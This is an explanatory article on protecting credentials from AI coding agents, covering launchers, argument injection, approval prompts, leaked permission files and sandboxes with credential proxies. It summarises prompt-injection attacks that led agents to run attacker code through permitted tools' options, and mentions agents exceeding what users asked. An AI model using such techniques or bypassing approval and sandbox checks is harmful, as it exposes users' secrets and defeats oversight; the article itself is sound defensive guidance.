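A launcher that runs Terraform through a shell normally puts the cloud key in the shell's environment, and the shell passes it to everything else on the line. Suppose the agent requests `terraform plan && ./run-tests`, where `&&` means that the second command runs if the first succeeds. The launcher's developer intended the key for Terraform and its two plugins, but the shell and the 30 test processes can receive it too:

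1 credential × (1 + 3 + 30) processes = 34 copies.

A list of arguments names one program to start, so the agent would have to request the tests separately. The launcher could then start them without the key.

A shell can also put a credential in a process's arguments. Agents often call web services with a command that begins `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN"`. The shell replaces the variable's name with the token before it starts `curl`, so other accounts can usually see the token by listing the process's arguments. The model can also send the token somewhere without knowing it, by writing the variable's name in a web request or a commit message.

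With a list of arguments, `curl` would receive the variable's name as ordinary text, and GitHub would reject the request. The agent would need a program that reads the token from its environment, such as `gh`. Recent versions of `curl` can also read environment variables if given a certain option, so the launcher has to control options as well.

### Permitted programs that start other programs

In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes successful attacks on three popular agents. RCE, or remote code execution, means running an attacker's code on someone else's machine. Each agent could run certain commands without asking a person. The company notes that most such agents already start commands without a shell.

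The attacks used argument injection. The attacker gets a permitted program to accept an argument that changes what it does, often by starting another program:

- One agent could run `go test`, which tests programs written in Go. The command has an option that names another program to run the tests with. The attack used it to start a shell and download code, although neither the shell nor the download tool was on the list of permitted commands.
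- Another agent blocked well-known options of this kind and asked a person before creating files. It didn't restrict the options of `git show`, which can write its output to a file, or of the search tool ripgrep, which can run a program on each file before searching it. The attack used one to create a file and the other to execute it.
- The remaining agent didn't let the model choose options. It had a separate function for each tool, and its file search placed the model's search term directly in an array for the program `fd`. A term that began with a dash became an option, and `fd` started the program named in it.

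Each attack needed only one prompt. In the examples, the prompt went directly to the agent, but Trail of Bits states that the same text works from code comments, repositories and log output. The company withheld the product names while it coordinated disclosure, so outsiders can't easily check the results. Three examples are also too few to establish how common the problem is, though Trail of Bits believes it is common. They show that a list of permitted program names is not enough, even when it contains only familiar development tools. A program started by one of these tools will normally inherit any credential in the tool's environment.

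OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, gives a related example in its guide for Python programmers. A script builds a `find` command as text that includes a folder's name, then splits the text into an array. If the name contains spaces, it becomes several arguments, and one of them can be the option that makes `find` run another program, even though no shell is involved. The launcher should therefore build the array from separate values and never join them into text that it later splits.

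### Restricting the arguments

Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main defence and considers argument checks weaker. A launcher that gives out credentials needs both, because a sandboxed program can still misuse a key it holds.

The launcher can fix the subcommand, the word that selects one of a program's functions, and accept only listed options. These rules for `terraform plan` are an illustration:

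| Argument | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `plan` | Must come first | Excludes `apply`, and also options that Terraform accepts before the subcommand |
| `-no-color` | Allowed | Changes only how the output looks |
| `-target=` and a resource address | Allowed if the value has the form of an address | Limits the plan to part of the infrastructure |
| `-out=` and a file name | The launcher chooses the file | A saved plan can contain secrets in plaintext |
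| `-chdir=` and a directory | Refused | Selects a different project configuration |
| Anything else | Refused | Nobody has reviewed it |

An option allowlist is easier to get right than a denylist, partly because programs accept the same option in several spellings and a denylist has to cover them all. Terraform accepts options with one dash or two, and many Linux tools accept shortened option names. An allowlist can accept one spelling and refuse the rest.

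dedene, in *claw-wrap*, describes a launcher for sandboxed agents that uses a denylist of text patterns. The sample configuration blocks `delete` followed directly by `--force`. If the program also accepts `--force` before `delete`, or has a short form of the option, that pattern will miss it. The launcher does check the arguments outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent can't edit the rules from inside. That protects the rules from tampering but doesn't make them complete.

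Arguments can also come from the environment. Terraform adds the contents of the variable `TF_CLI_ARGS` to its command line, so a launcher that checks the argument list but passes on this variable has checked only some of the arguments. An environment allowlist that omits the variable prevents this.

### The "--" separator

Many Unix programs interpret `--` as the end of the options and everything after it as ordinary values. If the file search had placed `--` before the model's search term, `fd` would have searched for the term instead of treating it as an option. The separator would not have helped the other two agents, because they let the model choose options.

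The `--` marker also works differently in different programs. Git uses it to separate versions of a project from file names, so a value in the version's place can still act as an option unless the launcher puts `--end-of-options` before it. `find` can misread a folder name that begins with a dash even after `--`, and the usual remedy is to put `./` in front of the name. When npm runs a project's script, it passes the arguments after `--` to that script, which may treat them as options.

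Even where the `--` separator works, a path after it can still lead to a credential file, so the launcher has to check that the path is inside the project.

### Typed operations

A typed operation doesn't let the model supply arbitrary arguments. For example, a harness could offer a `preview_changes` operation that takes a project from a fixed list and, optionally, a resource address. The launcher checks both values and builds the argument array. Trail of Bits considers this design much better than a list of safe commands, but the file search shows that it can fail if the launcher passes on an unchecked value.

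For simple file work, the harness can call a library function instead of starting another program. OpenSSF lists Python replacements for common commands, such as a `pathlib` function that finds files by name. Calling such a function starts no child process, so no child can inherit a credential and there is no command line to inject options into. The harness still has to restrict which folders the function can read.

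Someone has to write and maintain each typed operation, while models already know how to use ordinary command-line tools. Trail of Bits also points out that existing tools are fast and well tested. Typed operations are therefore most worthwhile for the few commands that need credentials.

### When the permitted program is a shell

The array `["bash", "-c", "wc -l notes; date"]` contains three strings, but Bash interprets the third as shell text. The semicolon therefore starts a second command, and Bash can expand any environment variable that holds a credential. On Unix-like systems, Python's `shell=True` does nearly the same thing, with `/bin/sh` as the program.

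Interpreters such as Python and Node.js also accept code as an argument. Some smaller utilities cause the same problem because they exist to start other programs. For example, `env` sets variables and then runs a command. A launcher that permits any of these with unrestricted arguments in effect permits every program on the machine.

A launcher should therefore give a credential to a shell or interpreter only if it also pins the script, and it should treat build tools with the same care. One plugin that starts command-line tools for the agent OpenClaw passes arguments as an array, without a shell, but its documentation, *Safe Agent CLI MCP*, says that the program it starts has its own behaviour and that the plugin is not a formal sandbox.

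### Why Windows is different

On Windows, a new process receives its arguments as one string. A library that accepts an array joins the arguments, adding quotation marks and backslashes where necessary, and the new program splits the string back into arguments. Most programs split it by the standard C library's rules, so the results are mostly consistent, as Albini (2024) explains in *CVE-2024-24576*, which concerns the Rust programming language.

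Batch files (scripts with names ending in `.bat` or `.cmd`) are an exception because Windows runs them through its command shell, `cmd.exe`, even if the programmer asked for no shell. That shell parses quoted text differently. For example, it doesn't treat a backslash before a quotation mark as an escape, so an argument that the library has quoted can end early, and the rest can run as a new command.

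In May 2018, years before most languages addressed the problem, a user called abigail reported it on Python's issue tracker. The report compared passing the same harmless arguments to an ordinary program and to a batch file. The program received them unchanged. With the batch file, `cmd.exe` treated `&&` as a separator, ran `echo` as a second command, and replaced `%PROGRAMFILES%` with the variable's value. If the variable had held a credential, the output would have included it. Another user, eryksun, replied that running a batch file directly carries the same risks as `shell=True`.

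The security researcher RyotaK reported the problem to the developers of several languages (*BatBadBut*, 2024). By April 2024, Haskell, Node.js, PHP and Rust had patches. Erlang, Go, Python and Ruby were changing their documentation, and Java's developers had decided not to fix it.

Rust's developers found no escaping method that worked for every argument, so Rust 1.77.2 returns an error when it can't escape an argument safely. That fix was incomplete because Windows ignores trailing spaces and full stops in file names, and a batch file with such a name bypassed Rust's check. Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024) rated the remaining problem low severity and announced a fix in Rust 1.81.0.

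Advice on starting batch files still differs between languages. Node.js doesn't allow `execFile` to start them, so the programmer has to request a shell explicitly. Contrary to their usual advice, Python's developers suggest `shell=True` for a batch file with untrusted arguments, because Python then escapes special characters. For languages without a patch, programmers should escape the arguments themselves, according to the security notice that Coopersmith (2024) forwarded to a mailing list. RyotaK gives a procedure for this but isn't sure it is the best one.

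A launcher that handles credentials can avoid most of this by refusing batch files. It should use a program's full path, including `.exe`, because a search for a bare name can find a batch file instead. JavaScript tools take some extra work because npm installs many of them on Windows as `.cmd` files. For these, the launcher can start `node.exe` directly and pass the path of the tool's main script as a fixed first argument.

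### Pipes and redirection without a shell

Argument lists suit commands that start one program with predictable options, such as `terraform plan` or a request to list open GitHub issues. They are awkward for exploratory work, where an agent may search a log, sort the matches and save the first 20 in a file. A shell can do this in one line, but without a shell, the launcher has to provide pipes, redirection and wildcards itself.

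It can do so by accepting a list of arrays. Suppose the agent wants only the lines of Terraform's plan that mention resources Terraform would destroy. It could request these two commands, with the output of the first going to the second:

`["terraform", "plan", "-no-color"]`

`["grep", "-F", "--", "will be destroyed"]`

The launcher then connects them:

1. It checks each array against the rules for that program.
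2. It creates a pipe.
3. It starts Terraform with the cloud key and connects Terraform's standard output to the pipe.
4. It starts `grep` without the key and connects the other end of the pipe to its standard input.
5. It closes its own copies of the pipe's ends, so that `grep` can tell when Terraform has finished.
6. It collects the output of `grep` and checks whether each program succeeded.

If a shell with the key in its environment ran the same pipeline, the shell, Terraform, the two plugins and `grep` would each hold a copy, five in total. The launcher's version needs only three because the launcher can choose a separate environment for each program.

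To redirect output, the launcher similarly checks the requested file's location, opens the file and connects it to the program's standard output. For wildcards, it can find the matching files with a library function and add each name to the array as a separate string. It should put `./` before relative names, because the program could otherwise treat a name that begins with a dash as an option.

Rebuilding every shell feature this way would waste a developer's time. Most of an agent's commands need no credentials, so the harness can keep running them in an ordinary shell with a filtered environment. The launcher can run the few that need credentials and save their output for the shell to process. Under a shared account, this arrangement is still only a hardening measure.

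## What should a person's approval cover, and when does it help?

A developer who has just typed one command in one terminal knows why a password manager's fingerprint prompt has appeared. Kovyrin (2026) observed in *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* that this stops being true when several agents are running. The prompt then shows only that something has requested access to 1Password, not which agent made the request, which credential it requested or which command will receive the value.

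The fingerprint prompt is an approval gate, a point where a person must agree before a launcher releases a credential or runs a command. Software can limit the launcher to what the person agreed to, but it can't ensure that the person read the prompt, and the evidence suggests that people often don't.

### From request to release in Agent Secret

Kovyrin built Agent Secret, the macOS launcher mentioned earlier, to put the missing details in the prompt. In one example, a project's configuration contains a profile for managing domain names at the internet company Cloudflare. The profile gives a reason ("Terraform DNS management"), a time limit of ten minutes, and a reference to a Cloudflare token in 1Password. It doesn't contain the token. A request then goes as follows:

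1. The agent asks Agent Secret to run `terraform plan` with this profile.
2. Agent Secret shows the developer the command, the working directory, the 1Password account, the reference and the reason.
3. The developer approves or refuses.
4. After an approval, Agent Secret fetches only the listed references and starts Terraform with the token in its environment.
5. According to Kovyrin, Agent Secret can record the time, command, directory, references and result in a local log, without the token.

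An approval can also cover later runs. Agent Secret's *Your agents ask for secrets. You approve exactly what they get* lists the limits on reuse: the command, directory, references, account, time and number of uses. If the developer allows reuse, a second `terraform plan` a few minutes later can start without a prompt, but `terraform apply` needs a new approval.

The ten-minute limit applies only to the approval. Terraform keeps the token until it exits, and Cloudflare will accept a stolen copy until the token expires or someone revokes it.

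Kovyrin's team has used the tool daily for months, with dozens of approvals on busy days. Kovyrin finds the prompts useful as short status reports, because a request is sometimes the first sign that an agent is going in the wrong direction. This is the opinion of the tool's author, who does not report how many requests the team refused or how many refusals prevented harm.

### What to tie an approval to

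An approval that leaves out a detail lets the agent choose that detail afterwards:

| The approval should specify | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The resolved program, meaning the exact file that will run | Another file named `terraform` receives the key |
| All the arguments | Approval of `terraform plan` also allows `terraform apply` |
| The working directory | The approved command runs on the production project instead of the test project |
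| The credential references | Approval meant for a test key releases the production key |
| An expiry time | An approval from Monday still works on Friday, when nobody is thinking about it |
| The number of uses | A developer agrees to publish one release, and the agent publishes ten |

Even all six don't cover the project's configuration, which, as explained earlier, can make an approved `terraform plan` run other programs.

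Kumar (2026), in *Threat Model (June 2026 reset)*, describes a way to enforce these limits in AegisAgent, a tool that checks agents' actions before they happen. Applied to a launcher, it works like this:

1. The launcher puts the details of the request in one record, written in a fixed format.
2. It computes a hash of the record and stores the hash with the person's approval.
3. Just before starting the command, it builds the record again from what it is about to run and computes a new hash.
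4. If the hashes differ, or the approval has expired, it refuses.
5. Otherwise it marks the approval as used and then starts the command.

Step 3 stops an agent from getting approval for one command and running another. In step 5, the launcher has to check the approval and mark it as used in a single operation, or two requests that arrive together could both use it.

The fixed format must also preserve the boundaries between arguments. If the launcher joins the arguments with spaces before hashing them, `["rm", "old notes"]` and `["rm", "old", "notes"]` produce the same hash, although the first command deletes one file and the second deletes two. Kumar also warns that if two components write the same action differently, the hashes won't match and the tool will refuse legitimate commands.

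Kumar rates the risk remaining after these measures as low for most attacks on approvals. This rating is the project's own judgement of its design, and the document lists tests to run but gives no results.

### Showing what will run

The text in the approval prompt has to come from the same record the launcher will execute. If the agent supplies a separate description, a developer may agree to "list the DNS records" while the launcher runs a command that deletes them. The hash check won't detect the mismatch, because the command hasn't changed since the approval, even though the developer never saw it.

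An approval prompt can mislead even when the record behind it is accurate. The two `rm` commands look identical if the prompt joins their arguments with spaces, so it should show each argument separately. Some invisible characters reverse the direction of text, and a launcher can display them as visible codes. A very long argument can push the important part out of view, so the launcher can refuse any command too long to display in full.

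The reason for a request is harder to check, because nothing in the command can confirm it. In Agent Secret, the agent writes the reason. An agent that has followed a planted instruction may give a convincing one, and it may not be lying if it has accepted the attacker's explanation.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing a person's approval with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. But a person supervising several agents needs some explanation, which the approval prompt can show below the command, labelled as the agent's own claim.

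### Lessons from an early version of Opaque

Opaque is a broker that holds credentials for AI coding tools. The project's own security assessment of its pre-release code, dated 12 February 2026, found several problems with approvals (Opaque, 2026). The project has since marked the assessment as historical and warns that it may not match the current code, so it is useful as a lesson in design but provides little information about the product today.

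The most serious problem was that approvals weren't tied to particular operations. Any program that could connect to the broker could make a fingerprint or password dialog appear and receive a yes or no. At that stage a yes released nothing, because the developers hadn't yet written the operations that would use credentials. The assessment warned that meaningless dialogs would teach the user to approve later ones that mattered. It recommended that only the broker request approval, and only while carrying out a particular operation.

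The broker also didn't check which program was making a request. It looked up each connecting program's account and process number but only logged them. File permissions kept other accounts out, but any process running under the same account could make requests. The recommended fix was to identify each program by its path and hash and refuse unknown ones. Opaque's *Zero-Knowledge Secrets Broker*, a later page, lists a similar check among the product's features.

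Finally, the requester wrote the text that appeared in the dialog. On a Mac, the dialog was Apple's own, so it looked official whatever the text was. The assessment recommended generating the text from the operation, its target and the requester's identity. Until that was ready, the broker could limit the text to 200 characters, remove control characters and put Opaque's name before the text.

The broker showed one dialog at a time and could keep it open for two minutes on a Mac, so a program that kept making requests could delay requests from other programs. The assessment suggested a short queue and a limit on how often a program may make requests. Such a limit also keeps a program from interrupting the person too often.

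If an approval can be given from the agent's own account, it isn't independent evidence that a person consented. In *Agent Vault*, loonshoot acknowledges this gap in a prototype. Opaque's architecture document proposes asking for a security key, a fingerprint or confirmation on a second device. These are better evidence that a person responded, but not that the person understood the request.

### How carefully do people read the prompts?

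Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reported 93% in an earlier post. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless.

The same article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

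Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. Both allowed the remaining 110.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and other differences between them could have contributed.

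The study has two larger weaknesses. The testers had nothing to lose in the test environment, and developers may take more care with a production database. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. But even if developers caught three times the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers caught, they would still approve most of them. The prompts displayed those commands accurately, so correct text, though necessary, is far from enough.

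Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. It found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and people may choose auto mode for different work.

People who tire of prompts can switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python with any arguments, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether.

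Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger. Still, developers evidently read plans and object to them, so it is better to ask them to approve a plan than yet another shell command in a long series.

### When a saved approval contains the password

Anthropic's documentation says that in Claude Code's manual mode, a person can approve an action once or allow it from then on. Claude Code saves a standing approval as a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The rule can cover an exact command or a pattern, such as any command that starts with `npm test`. If an exact command contains a password, the file stores the password in plaintext.

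In November 2026, the security company Apiiro published a study of how often these files become public. Claude Code tries to keep the file private by telling Git to ignore it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this instruction goes in the developer's personal Git settings, not in the project. The protection therefore doesn't follow the project to another machine, and it has no effect on a file that Git already tracks.

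Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories between 1 and 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. According to iTnews, 1,122 copies, or 1.1%, held at least one secret, and together they held 1,379 distinct secrets. These included:

- 379 database passwords
- 122 keys with broad access to databases at the hosting company Supabase
- 43 logins for public servers, some of them for the administrator's account
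- 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm
- 23 keys for Amazon Web Services.

The 2,539 secrets mentioned earlier come from 1,994 repositories. That count also includes secrets found in older versions of the file, settings that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts. It overlaps with the 1,379, so menow.fr's *Claude Code : ce clic pour gagner du temps* warns against adding the two. Most of the repositories belonged to individuals, but 63 organisations were also affected. One organisation had exposed the owner's password for the database of a medical-records app.

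Agents helped publish the files. Cybernews reports that in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file.

Apiiro also ran two popular secret scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, but only 300 files were flagged by both, and 215 were flagged by neither. Scanners mainly look for recognisable formats, such as the fixed prefix of a company's tokens, and a password typed after `PGPASSWORD=` often has no such format.

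Apiiro identified secrets by their format and context and didn't test whether they worked, so some of the 1,379 may have been expired, or placeholders that looked real. One organisation did confirm that its key had been live. The search covered public GitHub repositories, so it can't show how many files on private machines hold a password. It also didn't establish that anyone misused the credentials.

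Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets. He wrote that the team was now "looking into what we can do to prevent this" and that basic secret scanning was one option. He recommended auto mode over permission rules but agreed with a reader that the same exposure could occur in auto mode.

Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the ones it creates. The security company GitGuardian disputes this. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt produces. GitGuardian's evidence is stronger, since the gaps in the Git protection explain how files written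 by Claude Code could become public.

GitGuardian's count covers everything uploaded to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, including files that people later deleted. It found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. This partly fills the gap in Apiiro's study, but it covers a different set of files. New leaks fell from a peak of 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

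Apiiro advises developers to replace any credential the file has ever held, because deleting the file leaves copies in the project's history. It also recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands, which keeps passwords out of the file but permits more commands. GitLab's example is a saved `curl` command that contains a dummy token and requests one list of issues. The exact rule exposes the token but permits only that request. Replacing it with a pattern that permits `curl` with any arguments would remove the token, but would also let the agent send any data to any server.

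A credential reference avoids this choice. Agent Secret can tie an approval to an exact command because that command contains no secret.

### Asking every time, for a while, or never

Suppose an agent runs `terraform plan` 24 times a day, in six bursts of four, and each burst takes less than ten minutes. This example is illustrative:

| Policy | Prompts per day | Runs with no prompt |
|---|---|---|
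| Approval for each use | 24 | 0 |
| Approval that lasts ten minutes | 6 | 18 |
| Automatic release under a fixed rule | 0 | 24 |

Asking for approval every time is safest only if the developer reads all 24 prompts. Opaque advertises reusable approvals as preventing fatigue "without compromising security". That claim is too strong, because nobody reviews the 18 runs that reuse an approval, and the agent may have edited the project since the approval was given. Reuse is a reasonable trade-off for a read-only key if each approval has a short time limit and a maximum of four uses.

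A fixed rule suits a credential that can do little harm, such as a key that can only read a test project. The developer decides once, with time to think, which command may receive the key and in which directory. OpenClaw's *1Password secrets broker* describes a plugin with a separate approval policy for each secret and a history of access. The plugin lets an agent read selected fields instead of injecting them into a command, so approval can't limit a secret to one program.

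A classifier can handle requests that no fixed rule anticipates, but it makes mistakes about what the user has approved. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

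Requiring approval for each use suits credentials that a developer rarely needs and that can do serious damage, such as a key for changing production infrastructure or a token for publishing a package. A developer who sees two or three of these approval prompts a week has a fair chance of noticing one that makes no sense. Each approval should allow one use and expire within minutes.

For these credentials, the approval prompt can show the planned changes as well as the command. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later apply exactly that plan. The launcher can show the developer which resources the plan would create, change or destroy, include the file's hash in the approval, and check that the hash still matches before running `terraform apply`. The approval then covers those specific changes, and the agent can't alter them by editing the configuration afterwards.

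In a build pipeline or an overnight run, nobody may be available to approve a request. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, auto mode ends the process after repeatedly blocking actions. A launcher should similarly refuse to release a high-consequence credential when no one answers, and leave the saved plan for someone to review later.

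## When is a separate account, sandbox or credential proxy needed?

A launcher, its list of pinned programs and its approval prompt usually run under the developer's account, so a program under that account that tries to bypass them often can. The agent's own safety checks have a similar weakness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four general-purpose agents, including OpenClaw. All four enforced their file rules at the same privilege level at which they processed untrusted input, so an attacker who takes over that part of the program also controls the rules.

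A designer can put a credential beyond the agent's reach only by running the agent's programs behind a boundary they can't cross and keeping the credential on the other side. This takes more work than filtering or scoped injection, but it is worth doing when theft of the credential would be serious and the agent runs code that nobody has reviewed.

### Accounts, sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

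| Design | What enforces it | What it shares with the host | What to keep out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The kernel's checks on user IDs | The kernel, the network and any file that other accounts may read | Administrator rights and access to Docker's socket |
| Kernel sandbox | Kernel rules that the confined program can't remove | The kernel, usually the user account, and whatever the rules allow | The keychain, the SSH agent's socket and folders with credentials |
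| Container | The kernel, which gives the container its own view of the system | The kernel, and any folders and sockets the developer adds | Docker's socket and the home directory |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, which runs separate operating systems on one computer | The hardware, and any folders and connections the developer adds | The home directory and a forwarded SSH agent |

A separate account is the oldest of these designs. If the developer creates an account called `agent` and runs the harness there, the kernel's user ID check stops a test process from reading the starting environment of the developer's shell, and mode 0600 on the developer's credential files keeps the agent out. The developer still has to start the harness with a clean environment, because changing the account doesn't necessarily remove inherited variables. Both accounts also need to write to the project folder,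 so its permissions have to be set carefully.

A kernel sandbox can confine the agent without a second account. On Linux, a program can use Landlock to restrict itself without administrator rights. Salaün (2026) writes in *Landlock* that its purpose is to restrict ambient rights, such as general access to files or the network, for a set of processes. New threads and processes inherit the restrictions, according to the Linux kernel documentation, so the limits also apply to programs that inherit credentials they don't need. The comparable feature on macOS is commonly called Seatbelt.

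Linux namespaces give a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network, so a credential file can be absent from the sandbox. Containers use namespaces, usually with a separate set of system files.

A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw like the one Qualys found in Linux's process-access check could let code inside the container access more than it should. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a sandbox product that gives each agent a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM and can install whatever it needs. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* explains that the agent also gets its own Docker service, so the developer doesn't have to pass in the host's Docker socket.

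An agent in the virtual machine can still affect the host through the project folder, which Docker shares by default so that the agent can edit the developer's files directly. If the agent changes a Makefile and the developer later runs `make` in an ordinary terminal, the agent's commands run on the host with all five exported credentials. A post summarised in daily.dev's *The untrusted autonomous workload and AI sandboxes* gives Git hooks and package scripts as further examples. The developer can avoid this by giving the agent a separate copy of the project and reviewing its changes before running anything. Sharing more folders increases the risk, and the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* advises doing so only when the agent needs them.

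None of these designs protects a credential that the developer gives to the agent. If the harness starts in a virtual machine with the five credentials in its environment, the test suite and Terraform still receive 165 copies in total. The virtual machine protects the developer's other files, but any of the 30 test processes with network access can send the cloud key to an outsider. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) makes the same point about containers and microVMs.

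### How nono handles a request

Nono, an open-source sandbox from the company nolabs, includes a credential proxy that keeps the real credential outside the sandbox. Nono confines agents with Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and supports Windows only through a Linux system running inside Windows.

Suppose the agent needs to list a project's GitHub issues. According to the documentation for nono's proxy, the request would go as follows:

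1. Nono starts the proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy loads the GitHub token from the system's keychain into memory and generates a session token, a random 256-bit value.
2. Nono starts the agent inside the sandbox, with the proxy's local address and the session token in its environment.
3. A program in the sandbox sends its request to the proxy, with the session token in a header. The address includes the name of a configured service, in this case GitHub.
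4. The proxy compares the session token with its own copy and refuses the request if they differ.
5. The proxy checks the destination. The service's name determines which server it will contact, so the program can't have the GitHub token sent elsewhere.
6. The proxy adds the GitHub token in another header and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
7. GitHub answers, and the proxy returns the response to the program.

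Step 5 has a check-to-use gap like the one for program files, because a server's name can resolve to a different network address between the check and the connection. Nono closes the gap by looking up the address once, checking it and connecting to that same address. It always blocks the addresses of cloud metadata services, which can give a program the credentials of the cloud machine it runs on. It doesn't block private network addresses, because companies run internal services there. The developer therefore has to leave sensitive internal servers off the list of permitted hosts.

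All 33 processes in the running example might inherit the session token, but none would have the GitHub token. An outsider who received the session token could do little with it, because the proxy accepts connections only from the same machine and the token lasts for one session. A malicious test process inside the sandbox could still use the token to make any request the proxy permits.

### Closing the ways around a proxy

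A proxy does little good if the agent can read the credential where the proxy keeps it. The secrets manager fnox gives programs placeholders and replaces them with real credentials in outgoing requests. fnox's *Credential proxy* warns that this "is not a sandbox". A process running as the same user can read fnox's settings and stored logins, or run the fnox command that retrieves a secret.

The sandbox has to block the agent's access to the keychain, the password manager's login and the proxy's memory. It also has to stop the agent from editing the proxy's rules, or the agent could add a server of its own.

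Many proxies also have a private key of their own to protect. To add a header to an encrypted request, a proxy must first decrypt it, which requires presenting the proxy's own certificate in place of the website's. Anyone who has that certificate's private key can impersonate other websites to every program that trusts the certificate. Fnox keeps this key only in memory.

In *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, joe-b-security built a broker into a harness and ran four trials with a local model. In one, the model requested a list of models from OpenAI, and the broker added the key to the request. The key did not appear in the saved session. In another, the model tried to contact a server directly, and the macOS sandbox refused the connection.

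In the most instructive trial, the model was asked to print the file that held the key. The sandbox allowed the read, so the key reached the harness, where a text filter replaced it before it entered the session history. Like other filters that match text, this one would have missed an encoded copy. The demonstration used a plaintext file as a stand-in, and joe-b-security recommends a secrets manager for real use. A secrets manager helps only if the sandbox also blocks access to the manager's login.

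A credential proxy doesn't by itself prevent direct network access. Programs usually get the proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which they can ignore. A program that ignores them still doesn't get the GitHub token, because only the proxy has it, but it can send source code, or another credential it has found, to any server without the proxy checking or recording the request.

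The kernel can close this route. Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* shows that Landlock can restrict outgoing TCP connections, which most web requests use, only from version 4 of its interface. Its rules specify ports rather than servers, so permitting only one server requires an additional control, such as a network namespace. GitLab's *GHSA-72w7-mf9g-733p* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that left nono's proxy-only rule unenforced on older kernels when developers used nono through Python. A tool that depends on a kernel feature like this should check for it at start-up and exit if it is missing.

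### Where four designs put the credential

| Design | What holds the credential | What the agent can request | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nono's per-tool sandboxes | A proxy outside the sandboxes | The commands and web requests in each tool's policy | Someone has to write the policies |
| Infisical's local proxy | A proxy outside the sandbox | Web requests, with credentials added for configured services | Requests to other sites pass through by default |
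| Opaque | A broker on the same machine | Named operations | Someone has to program each operation |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A proxy and a gateway in separate containers | Reads at once, and writes after checks | It works only in GitHub's pipelines |

A single sandbox gives the test suite and Terraform the same access to the proxy. Instead, nolabs' *nono* can start a tool in its own sandbox, with separate files, network access and credentials. In one of its examples, the agent may run GitHub's command-line tool `gh` only to list or view issues. `gh` receives a stand-in for the token, and the proxy accepts only requests that read the issues of one project. This access ends when the command finishes. With a similar policy for Terraform, the 30 test processes couldn't use the cloud key even through the proxy.

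Infisical, a secrets manager, offers a simpler arrangement for a developer's own machine that puts one sandbox around the whole agent. Infisical's *Local agent proxy* states that "the sandbox is the security boundary here". The agent can read most files, but not the keychain or the usual credential folders. Infisical also removes the addresses of the SSH agent and similar services from the agent's environment. A project's settings file can't switch the sandbox off, which avoids one of the problems Datadog found with trusted repositories.

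Infisical also filters environment variables by name, using a longer word list than Codex does. It would remove four of the developer's five credentials but miss `DATABASE_URL`, leaving 33 copies of that password. The agent can't connect to the database directly, because the proxy is its only outbound connection and carries only web traffic. But the proxy forwards requests to unknown sites by default, so a test process could send the password to one. Developers should set it to block unknown sites, as Fnox does by default.

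The isolation makes some ordinary work harder. An agent in Infisical's sandbox can't use a database running on the developer's machine, and on Linux the developer can't connect to a web server the agent started. If Linux can't provide the private network, Infisical warns the developer and continues with a shared one, so the agent can still make direct connections. If the rest of the sandbox is also unavailable, as on a standard installation of Ubuntu 24.04, Infisical doesn't start the agent. Infisical has no sandbox on Windows.

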